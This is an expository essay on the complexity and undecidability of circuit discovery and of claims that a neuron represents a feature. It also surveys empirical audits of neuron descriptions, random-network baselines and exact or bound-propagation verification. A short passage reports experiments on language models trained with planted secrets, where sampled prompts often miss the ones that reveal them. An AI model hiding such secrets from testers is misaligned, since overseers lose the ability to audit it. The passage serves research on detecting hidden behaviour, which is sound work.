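Researchers often want to know how several units work together. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard such questions are to answer for ordinary feedforward networks. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons and compare "local" questions, about one or more given inputs, with "global" questions, about all inputs.

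| Question | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most $u$ neurons produce the network's output by themselves? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Does removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can we get the output for one input by copying the values of at most $k$ neurons into runs on others? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output stay the same whichever $k$ neurons we remove from a given set? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
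| Which neurons reach a threshold on every input in list X and on none in list Y? | Polynomial time | Open |

The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains NP and is probably larger. Finding a small circuit that works for all inputs belongs to it because, even if someone gives us the circuit, we still have to compare it with the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap helps to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a test set but not elsewhere.

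Finding a small circuit that works remains hard even when the network is shallow. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find even a circuit whose size is close to the minimum.

The last row of the table is closest to the question of what a unit represents. We can run the network on a list of texts about dogs and a list of other texts, and see which neurons distinguish the two lists. This is fast but only shows how the neurons behave on those texts. Adolfi and colleagues leave the global version open. If it requires a neuron to stay below the threshold on every input outside X, it must be hard, because even when X is empty it includes the question of whether the unit $h$ ever fires.

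A weaker goal can make a problem much easier. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the network's output on a given input and we know at least one neuron in it whose removal would change that output. Other neurons in the circuit may be unnecessary. Such a circuit is easy to find. Suppose we remove the network's neurons in some fixed order. The whole network works and we assume an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron must change the output. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons.

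A common method for automated circuit discovery removes components one at a time, as long as this has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the NP-hard problems in the table. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it finds quasi-minimal circuits, and that this is why its results can be useful but also contain many unnecessary neurons.

### Deployed models

A deployed language model has a maximum text length and uses fixed-width numbers. It can therefore read only finitely many texts, and running it on each one would show whether a unit ever fires. The question is decidable for such a model, but checking every text would take too long. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

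The hardness results don't prove that every question about a deployed model is this hard to answer, because a trained network may have a structure that makes a particular unit easy to check. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible in principle but think the evidence so far is against it.

Testing only a sample of prompts takes little compute, but it can miss rare cases. Feng and Stiller trained language models on planted secrets and recorded their responses to all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt made a model reveal its secret. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every revealing prompt in about 41% of these cases.

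Even a complete test applies only to the exact way the model runs. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in batches instead of one at a time, they got a different answer about whether any prompt revealed the secret in one of 48 cases. When they repeated the single-prompt runs in the same order, they got identical outputs. Batching probably changed the answer by changing the order of the additions, and with it the rounding. To ask whether a unit in a deployed model ever fires, we therefore have to specify the arithmetic as well as the weights.

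We also have to specify how much memory the model can use. If the model is an agent that can write files and read them later, those files are part of the system's state. The system has finitely many states for any fixed amount of storage, but if the operators can keep adding storage, the undecidability results for agents with unlimited memory apply again.

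## What follows for the claim that a unit represents a feature?

Researchers who study a unit in a language model usually want to say what it represents, for example that it is a "dog unit". This can mean several things:

- **Selectivity:** the unit fires only on texts about dogs.
- **Coverage:** it fires on all texts about dogs.
- **Causal role:** changing its value changes the model's behaviour in the way that a change from dogs to another subject would.
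- **Regularity:** on a stated range of inputs, such as a test set, it usually fires when the text is about dogs and usually stays at zero when it isn't.

A unit can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. If it fires only on "poodle", it is selective for dogs but covers few of them. If it fires on every text, it covers all dogs but is not selective. If all its outgoing weights are 0, it has no causal role, even if it fires on exactly the right texts.

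Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, test selectivity and coverage together by checking whether a neuron activates on all and only the strings that refer to a concept. They test the causal claim separately, because a network can encode information that it never uses.

We can check a claim about regularity by running the network on every input in the stated range, provided that the range is a finite list and every run finishes. The undecidability results affect the other three claims when those claims cover every possible input.

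### From "never fires" to "fires only on X"

A small construction turns a question about halting into a question about what a unit represents. It is derived here from Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks and isn't a published result.

Let X be a property that a program can check, such as "the text contains the word *dog*". Recurrent networks with exact values can run any program, so one part of a network can check X while another part ignores the input and simulates a machine M. Let $d$ be a unit that switches to 1 and stays there if the input has X, and otherwise stays at 0. Let $h$ be a unit that does the same if M halts. We add two more units:

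$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(d + h), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(d + h - 1)$$

| Unit | If M never halts | If M halts |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | Fires exactly on X | Fires on every input |
| $v$ | Never fires | Fires exactly on X |

The unit $u$ always covers X, but it is selective only if M never halts. The unit $v$ is always selective, but it covers X only if M halts. An algorithm that could check either selectivity or coverage for every network would therefore solve the halting problem.

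The causal claim is also undecidable, by the earlier argument about whether one unit can ever affect another. If $v$ is the network's output, $d$ can affect it only if M halts, but $d$ fires on exactly the inputs with X whether or not M halts. So even if we know every input that activates a unit, we have no general way to determine whether the unit ever affects the output.

For a transformer that reads a text once, we can use the encoder from the tiling proof, with the last layer changed so that its output unit $h$ fires only on correct triangles. We add an attention head that gives the token "dog" a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0. Hardmax attends to the highest scores, so the average score at those positions is 1 if the text contains "dog" and 0 if it doesn't. With this average as $d$, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(d + h)$ fires only on texts that contain "dog" exactly when no correct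 triangle exists. (None of the tile symbols is "dog".)

Gurushankar and Grover needed a step like this to get from their theorem about whether a node is ever active to their conclusion about whether it represents a message such as a reward. The conclusion does hold if "represents a reward" means "is active on rewards and nothing else", because we can then use the unit $u$.

We can also go in the other direction. Suppose that a network reads its input once, that $\ell$ is a unit with the value 1 on inputs with X and 0 on all others, and that some other unit $a$ never exceeds a number $K$. Then the unit

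$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - K\ell)$$

fires exactly when $a$ fires on an input without X. So $a$ is selective for X if and only if this new unit never fires. Any method that can prove that units never fire can therefore also prove selectivity, provided that we have a unit like $\ell$.

### Can anyone certify such a claim?

It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. A unit represents X only if it fires on nothing but X.
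2. No algorithm can determine, for every network and every unit, whether this is the case.
3. Therefore, nobody can certify that a unit represents X.

Step 3, however, doesn't follow from the first two. Step 2 rules out a single method that works for every network, but many particular claims are still easy to prove. For example, the attention head in the last construction can have a positive average only if some token is "dog", so $d$ fires only on texts with that word. Even $\mathrm{ReLU}(d + h)$ is provably selective if we choose a tiling problem that we know has no solution, such as the checkerboard with a black final tile.

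The theorem doesn't show that any particular claim is false. If M never halts, $u$ does fire only on X, whether or not anyone can prove it. False claims of selectivity are easier to settle in principle, because if a program can check whether an input belongs to X, a search through the inputs eventually finds a counterexample. But no method can certify every true claim without also certifying some false ones.

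Step 2 also depends on the idealisations in the proofs, so it doesn't apply to deployed models, which have a maximum text length and fixed-width numbers.

Step 1 is also open to objection. Many researchers who call something a dog unit would keep the name even if the unit fired on one odd text. They are claiming a general pattern, which the argument doesn't address.

### Concepts that no program can check

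The theorem applies only if X has an exact definition, and many human concepts don't have one. For example, it is unclear whether a text about wolves, hot dogs, or a man called Dog counts as a text about dogs. Until someone decides, there is no fact about whether a unit that fires on these texts is selective for dogs. This vagueness is different from undecidability, because whether a machine halts is always a definite fact.

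Huang and colleagues found many such problems in descriptions a language model had written for neurons. The description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Another, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might include all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Even "years between 2000 and 2003" is ambiguous, since it may or may not include 2000 and 2003.

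One solution is to have a program label whether each string fits a description, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. They then checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. With a fixed labelling program, selectivity becomes a precise claim about the program's labels, so a unit that tracks dogs perfectly would fail the test on any text that the program labels wrongly.

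Huang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to write explanations of units in a programming language than in English. This would make it possible to check whether an input fits an explanation, but the program is easier to write for "begins with the letters *an*" than for "is about dogs".

### Testing the descriptions of GPT-2 neurons

In practice, claims about what neurons represent often fail empirical tests before undecidability becomes relevant. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity, then measured the correlation between the predicted and real activity. About 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8.

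Huang and colleagues chose 300 of these top-scoring neurons at random and tested each description in two ways. To test coverage, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. To test selectivity, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired and checked whether the strings fit the description.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and 50% of the strings they fired on fit the descriptions. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" fired on a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but missed one about shopping on Thursday. It also fired on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The researchers selected sentences that could expose errors, so the rates on ordinary text may differ. Still, one clear counterexample refutes a claim that a neuron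 is strictly selective.

The descriptions had some value. Huang and colleagues combined coverage and selectivity into one number, the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect description. The average was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they paired descriptions with random neurons. Predicting the concept from 16 neurons with similar descriptions raised the score to 0.73. But 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, which means much of the information was spread across the layer.

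The causal test used tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve perfectly. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the one it has when the year in the prompt is 2000 should make the model output 2001.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had such an effect. They then replaced larger groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions, and on most tasks these groups did about as well as random ones. Groups whose activity correlated with the concept did much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons.

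### Why the scores looked good

A high GPT-4 score didn't predict a good result in these tests. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the GPT-4 score and the F1 score was −0.1. Huang and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but Bills and colleagues calculated the score from only ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. If one text in 10,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.05%, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score.

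*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 ways of scoring descriptions of neurons. One example is a neuron that fires only on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column shows the number of pictures that both fit the description and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that fit the description, make the neuron fire, or both.

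| Description | Selectivity | Coverage | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Cat | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Selectivity alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and coverage alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". (Both papers call coverage "precision" and selectivity "recall", because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

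A common way to evaluate a description of a neuron is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only selectivity, and only for the strongest activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this method doesn't test whether the description fits inputs that activate the neuron less strongly, or whether every input that fits the description activates the neuron.

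Oikarinen and colleagues also ran two simple checks on each scoring method. They took correct labels and either removed half of the positive ones or added as many wrong ones at random. A good method should give the damaged labels a lower score, but only five of the 18 methods clearly passed both checks. Rare concepts caused most of the failures. If a neuron fires on one input in 10,000, a description that covers twice as many inputs still agrees with the neuron 99.99% of the time.

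### Newer units, same problems

Many neurons fire on several unrelated patterns, so they aren't selective for the one pattern a description might name. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to separate these patterns and revise the description based on how the neuron responds. On three open models, its descriptions matched the neurons' activity better than descriptions written in a single pass.

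A description such as "dogs, or French verbs, or dates" can be selective even when "dogs" isn't. But the longer the list, the less it resembles a claim that the unit represents one thing. With a long enough list, we could describe any unit's behaviour on a finite set of texts.

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. These directions are often easier to describe than neurons, but many have poor coverage. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used language models to write new texts with the same semantic properties as texts that activate a direction. Many directions that seemed easy to interpret often failed to fire on the new texts, even though human raters confirmed that these resembled the originals. Average coverage fell as the number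 of directions grew in all seven kinds of autoencoder they studied.

This suggests one way a larger autoencoder can mislead. A direction that fires on only some texts about dogs can have examples that are all about dogs. Nobody sees the texts about dogs that it missed, because the examples include only texts on which it fired.

### Neurons that match their description on average

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) studied a small network whose task has an exact definition. They trained a two-layer transformer to classify logical formulas by whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Each formula had ten clauses of two parts each and up to five variables. The transformer classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

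A formula with five variables has 32 possible assignments of true and false. Palumbo and colleagues found 34 neurons in the transformer's second layer that together determine the answer, and each seemed to test the formula on some of the assignments. If any of these neurons fires strongly, the transformer outputs "satisfiable".

To describe a neuron, the researchers took each assignment and averaged the neuron's activation over formulas that the assignment satisfies. If the average was above 0.5, they added the assignment to the neuron's list. The description predicts that the neuron's activation exceeds 0.5 exactly when an assignment on its list satisfies the formula.

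This property is completely checkable, since a program can substitute the values and see whether the formula is true. Yet on about 31% of formulas, the descriptions were wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons. An average above 0.5 doesn't mean that every activation is above 0.5, and some assignments even lowered a neuron's activation. More complicated descriptions, in the form of decision trees, reduced the figure to about 18%. (The error rate for a single neuron may be much lower, because one wrong neuron is enough for a formula to count.)

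These errors rarely changed the transformer's final answer. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced the neurons' real values with values computed from the descriptions, the answer changed for about 0.3% of formulas with the simple lists and 1.3% with the decision trees, even though the simple lists described the neurons less accurately.

One reason is that a single active neuron is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable", so an error in another neuron often doesn't change the answer. The researchers also gave every neuron that should be active a value of 2, well above the threshold. Without this boost, the answer changed for about 13.5% of formulas with the lists and 25% with the decision trees.

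A description can therefore be good enough to predict what a network does and still be wrong about when each neuron fires. All these rates also depend on the random formulas in the test. Palumbo and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a valid interpretation, which only has to be right with high probability for inputs from a stated distribution. They consider agreement on every input too strong a requirement in practice.

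They used a solver, a program that can reason about all formulas at once, to check whether the descriptions, treated as an algorithm, would evaluate every formula correctly. But the evidence that the neurons follow these descriptions comes from samples.

### Neurons for celebrities

Neuroscientists had run into the problem of untested inputs long before. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch describe using electrodes to record single neurons while patients looked at pictures. The patients had severe epilepsy, and the electrodes were in their brains for several days so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. In one patient, the researchers found a neuron that responded strongly to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to pictures of dozens of other people, places and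 animals.

The next day, the researchers showed the patient more pictures related to Aniston, and the neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Another neuron that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda. The researchers concede that they can't prove a neuron fires for only one person, because they can't test every concept.

This concession comes from incomplete evidence, not from undecidability. The researchers had a few days, a limited number of pictures, and no access to the equivalent of the neuron's weights. No finite set of pictures could have ruled out a response to some other picture.

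The case also shows that a claim about selectivity can be kept after a counterexample by broadening the concept. The researchers note that one could say the first neuron represents "the two blond women from Friends" and the second represents Jedi. They consider it a matter of semantics whether these still count as neurons for a single concept. If we may broaden the concept after every surprise, no observation can refute the claim that the unit represents something, so the claim is testable only if we fix the concept before we look at new inputs.

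A neuron may also fire in response to a concept without being necessary for recognising it. The researchers believe the patient didn't need the neuron to recognise Aniston, but that it was important for forming new memories about her.

Artificial networks have similar units. According to Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation*, the human recordings inspired a study of CLIP, a network that connects images with text. The study's main example is a neuron that responds to Spider-Man. Researchers can show such a network millions of images and inspect all its weights, which is impossible with a patient.

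### Does a unit have one fixed meaning?

So far, we have assumed that there is some X for the unit to represent. A popular view in interpretability research goes further, holding that each important direction in a network stands for one concept that people can understand, and that a large enough catalogue of directions would describe everything the network does. Some researchers reject this view.

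The world doesn't come divided into basic concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a group of breeds. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. An autoencoder with room for nine directions may instead learn one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "red square", and its list of directions wouldn't show that colour and shape are separate. With enough room, it could learn one direction for each training example.

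A second objection is that some units may track the computation rather than anything in the input. In Siegelmann and Sontag's network, for example, four units pass a 1 around a loop to mark the steps. Each of these units fires on every input, so their activation sets are identical and don't show that the units act as a clock.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the more general problem that a system can act on knowledge without storing it in any particular place. For example, a chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favours it. We can find where the program records its choice, but it may not record the reason anywhere. If networks work like this, a complete catalogue of what their units represent could leave out something important, such as a goal.

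Defenders of the catalogue can reply that researchers have found many directions with a clear meaning, and that changing some of them has the expected effect. In some language models, for instance, a single direction influences whether the model refuses a request. The critics accept this, but it doesn't show that every direction has a clear meaning.

Another reply still treats features as directions but drops the requirement that people can understand them. A unit that looks meaningless may then represent something we have no word for. This version is hard to test, but it would be undermined if part of the network had a clear function that we couldn't break down into separate directions. Researchers have reported features that seem to need more than one dimension.

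One could also keep a fixed meaning by defining X, the feature a unit represents, as the set of inputs that activate the unit. Every unit would then represent exactly one feature, but saying so would tell us nothing about the unit, because it would be true whatever the unit did.

The critics suggest that a unit's meaning depends on how the network uses it, much as Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the meaning of a word is its use. If they are right, even a complete activation set would not settle what a unit represents. For example, the unit $d$ always fires exactly on X but affects the output only if M halts. An algorithm that computed activation sets would answer questions about selectivity and coverage, but we would still have to find out what the rest of the network does with the unit.

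### Several explanations for one network

Several incompatible explanations may fit a network even when we can compute everything about it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough for them to list every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR on its own.

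A search of a network with six hidden neurons found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. It also found an average of about 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 ways to match one of them to the network. All 159 passed a strict causal test, which requires swapping values in the network to have the same effect as swapping them in the algorithm.

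Some of the ambiguity about which feature a neuron represents comes from the choice of threshold. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y)$ has the value 0 on (0, 0), 1 on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 on (1, 1). It computes OR if we count every value above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Its activation set corresponds to OR only because we have agreed on zero as the threshold, and later neurons may respond to the difference between 1 and 2.

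The ambiguity grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't make the explanation unique, and preferring simpler explanations didn't either. These are toy networks, and larger ones with harder tasks may be different. However, a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

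The search through the XOR network finishes and returns thousands of answers, so the difficulty is choosing between them, not undecidability. A faster computer, or even a solution to the halting problem, wouldn't help us choose. Méloux and colleagues point out that the choice may not matter if we only want to predict and control the network, because several explanations can do that equally well. But it does matter if we say that a neuron *is* the network's OR gate.

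### Structure in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis at the time, they found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested a huge number of points without correcting for those that would appear to respond by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar cases from AI research. In one demonstration, they set all the weights of BERT, a language model, at random and gave it 300 film reviews. Several directions in the network still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier that read the network's internal values predicted this better than chance. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders produce directions that look meaningful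 in transformers with random weights, and that causal methods can find explanations in them too.

A random network turns different words into different numbers, so some of the information in a review survives. A unit in such a network may therefore fire more often on positive reviews, which would make the claim of regularity true. But the network has never learned to judge reviews, so the correlation is no evidence that it uses the unit to judge them.

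Méloux and colleagues propose a comparison with random networks, a test they call "a very low bar". Researchers would apply the same method to a trained network and to copies with random weights, and count a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. For classifiers that read internal values, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

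Causal tests can also miss a real role. Large networks often have several parts that can do the same job. If we switch off one unit, another part may take over and keep the output the same. The unit then seems to have no causal role, even though the network was using it before.

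## What guarantees about a unit are still possible?

A method for certifying claims about units is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. The undecidability results show that no method can be both for the claim that a unit never fires, at least for idealised networks. Sound methods that certify only some true claims are still possible, and researchers disagree about how much they can achieve.

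### Two arguments against guarantees

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying that AI systems behave as intended on all inputs can be sound, complete and fast. The argument would apply equally to claims about units, though Agarwal doesn't direct it at interpretability and lists interpretability among the ways forward.

The first part relies on Rice's theorem for systems that can simulate any Turing machine, and on NP-hardness for feedforward ReLU networks. Both results do support it, because a complete procedure would have to work for every system in the class. Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to deployed language models, because their context and precision are limited.

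The second part relies on the fact that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when $x$ is above a threshold $\theta$. The classifier counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those thresholds, so tests on other inputs can't tell them apart. Any finite set of tests leaves a gap that could contain two such thresholds, one aligned and one not.

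This holds only if the procedure can't inspect the classifier's weights, since anyone who has them can read off $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05. The second part is therefore a limit on testing that uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Agarwal's experiment uses the weights to prove a property of a small network for infinitely many inputs.

Peter Park makes a different argument in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022). A system is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to run it. Park thinks this is probably true of advanced AI systems in complex environments, as it seems to be of ecosystems and brains. If so, studying the details of a network is unlikely to yield reliable predictions in the time available. As a warning, Park cites the Human Brain Project, which spent years and $1.6 billion without producing an accurate model of the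 brain. Park thinks simple models of a system can still make reliable predictions, but only about a few things.

The undecidability results give the first premise some support for idealised networks, because no general method can predict whether a halting neuron will fire. But some things about such a network are still easy to predict. All the units in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks have values between 0 and 1, so if $h$ is the value of a halting neuron, a unit with the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$ never fires. We can prove this without knowing whether the simulated machine halts.

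Several commenters on the post make a similar point. We can predict that the chess program AlphaZero will beat us, even though we can't predict its moves without running it. We can also predict a lot about people from their goals and habits, although brains are as complex as Park's other examples. One commenter objects that predictability is a matter of degree, and that calling a system "irreducible" hides this. Others note that researchers can read every weight of a network and repeat experiments on identical copies, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

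Park agrees that rough predictions would be useful, but doubts that researchers can extract them quickly or rely on them in unfamiliar environments. A commenter who agrees with Park adds that the danger may lie in how a system interacts with the world, which its weights alone don't determine. This objection also applies to proofs about a unit, because they cover a stated range of inputs and don't help if the environment produces inputs outside it.

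A third argument concerns the length of explanations. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that, apart from small terms,

$$\text{length of explanation} + \text{average surprise} \;\ge\; \text{average complexity of the answers}$$

All three quantities are in bits. The surprise is low when the model gives the right answers a high probability. The complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. The explanation has to determine the model's behaviour completely. A model that does well on complex tasks therefore can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts that matter.

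The inequality is less restrictive than it sounds, because an answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. If a chatbot's answers average 500 characters, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than 500 characters. The inequality also doesn't apply to a claim about a single unit, which describes only a small part of the model's behaviour.

### Checking every input exactly

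For a small feedforward network, we can determine exactly whether a unit ever fires. Here is a network with two layers, whose inputs $x$ and $y$ are between 0 and 1:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(b - a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

To find out whether $v$ ever fires, we look for the largest possible value of $b - a - \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. We describe the ReLU in $b$ with a switch $s$, which is 0 or 1, and a variable $b'$ for the amount that the ReLU cuts off:

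$$x - y = b - b', \qquad 0 \le b \le s, \qquad 0 \le b' \le 1 - s$$

If $s$ is 1, then $b'$ is 0 and $b$ is $x - y$. If $s$ is 0, then $b$ is 0. The unit $a$ doesn't need a switch because $x + y$ is never negative.

The total is $-a - \tfrac{1}{2}$ when $s = 0$ and $(x - y) - (x + y) - \tfrac{1}{2} = -2y - \tfrac{1}{2}$ when $s = 1$. Both are at most $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so $v$ never fires. If the largest total were positive, the solver would return an input that makes $v$ fire.

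In a larger network, the solver can rule out combinations of switches without trying each one. It can let some switches take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve, and if the highest possible total is still too low, it can discard all the combinations of those switches at once. In the worst case, though, the solving time still grows exponentially.

Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, used this method to shrink image classifiers without changing what they compute. They looked for stable neurons, whose ReLU either always outputs zero or always passes its input through unchanged. They allowed any image with pixel values between 0 and 1 as input, so their results cover even random noise.

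Earlier methods solved separate optimisation problems for each neuron. Serra and colleagues replaced these with a single search. They first ran the network on the training images and recorded which neurons had been both on and off. A solver then looked for inputs that put the remaining neurons into a state they hadn't been in yet. Once it proved that no such inputs were left, any neuron seen in only one state had to be stable. This was typically 83 times faster than the previous method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

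They found almost no stable neurons in networks trained in the ordinary way. But when they added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, they could remove about 20% of the neurons from sufficiently large MNIST classifiers with no loss of accuracy. A run on a network with two layers of 100 neurons took three to four seconds. They increased the size until most runs exceeded a three-hour limit, and the networks they tested had at most 1,600 hidden neurons.

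The same method can check selectivity. If linear inequalities describe the inputs that lack a feature X, we add them to the constraints and ask whether the unit ever fires on such an input.

### Following ranges through the layers

Bound propagation is faster, but it doesn't always give an answer. We start with the range of each input and calculate a range for each unit, layer by layer. In the example, $x + y$ is between 0 and 2, so $a$ is too. The difference $x - y$ is between −1 and 1, so $b$ is between 0 and 1. The total for $v$ is therefore at most $1 - 0 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

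This limit is correct but too high to prove that $v$ never fires. It combines the largest $b$ with the smallest $a$, but no input produces both. When $b$ is 1, $x$ must also be 1, which makes $a$ at least 1.

One solution is to split the inputs into smaller ranges. If $x$ is at most ½, then $b$ is at most ½ and $a$ is at least 0. If $x$ is at least ½, then $b$ is at most 1 and $a$ is at least ½. The total is at most 0 in both cases, so $v$ never fires.

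Another solution is to use formulas as limits instead of numbers. Since $x - y$ is between −1 and 1, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so

$$b \le \frac{x - y + 1}{2}$$

Substituting this into the total gives at most $-\tfrac{1}{2}x - \tfrac{3}{2}y$, which is never positive.

| Method | Upper limit on the total for $v$ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | ½ | None |
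| Ranges, with $x$ split in two | 0 | Never fires |
| Straight-line limits | 0 | Never fires |
| Mixed-integer program | −½ (exact) | Never fires |

Zhong and colleagues used linear bounds to find stable neurons in much larger image classifiers. Their largest network had 286,820 ReLU neurons. Removing the neurons that never fire and merging those that are always on took 3.5 seconds and left an average of about 7,200. Across all their networks, the number of neurons fell by a factor of 10.6 on average.

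The reductions were so large because the input ranges were much smaller than those Serra and colleagues used. Each result covers one image and every image made by changing its pixels slightly. A different set of neurons may be stable for another image.

The remaining neurons aren't necessarily unstable, because the limits may be too loose to prove them stable. In a network of 1,536 neurons, the standard limits left 992 unresolved on average, while a slower method with tighter limits left 901.

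### Texts of any length

Bound propagation can also work when the length of the input is unlimited. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, apply it to state space models, which update a list of numbers at each token. In Mamba, a well-known model of this kind, each number follows the rule

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t$$

where $a_t$ and $u_t$ depend on the input and $a_t$ is between 0 and 1.

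Suppose we have calculated that $a_t$ is always between 0 and 0.9 and $u_t$ between 0 and 0.5. If $h$ is between 0 and 5 at some step, then at the next step it is at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. Since $h$ starts at 0, it never exceeds 5, so a unit with the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 5)$ never fires on a text of any length. This calculation is enough to prove that the unit never fires, even though whether a state space model accepts any text is undecidable in general.

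For other models, the same method can fail completely. Some state space models rotate pairs of numbers. Xie and Alanwar give an example in which each step, apart from a small input, replaces $(h, k)$ with

$$\big(0.6(h + k),\; 0.6(k - h)\big)$$

This brings the point $(h, k)$ about 15% closer to zero at every step, so the numbers stay small. But if we only know that $h$ and $k$ are each between −1 and 1, the new values could each be anywhere between −1.2 and 1.2. The calculated ranges grow by 20% per step, without limit, because they form a square, and each rotated square needs a larger square around it. Discs don't have this problem, so using them instead gives bounds that stay small.

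In tests on trained models, Xie and Alanwar could certify a text's classification after any number of repetitions of an earlier passage, even if each repetition changed slightly. They could also cover all texts made from a given set of tokens, but the results were informative mainly when the set contained a single token. Their proofs assume exact arithmetic, so rounding in a deployed model could still change the classification.

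### Attention heads in GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves claims about attention heads in language models with up to 355 million parameters. One claim is that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the input changes slightly. In terms of units, this means that for every other token, a unit that subtracts the favoured token's score from that token's score must never fire under these changes.

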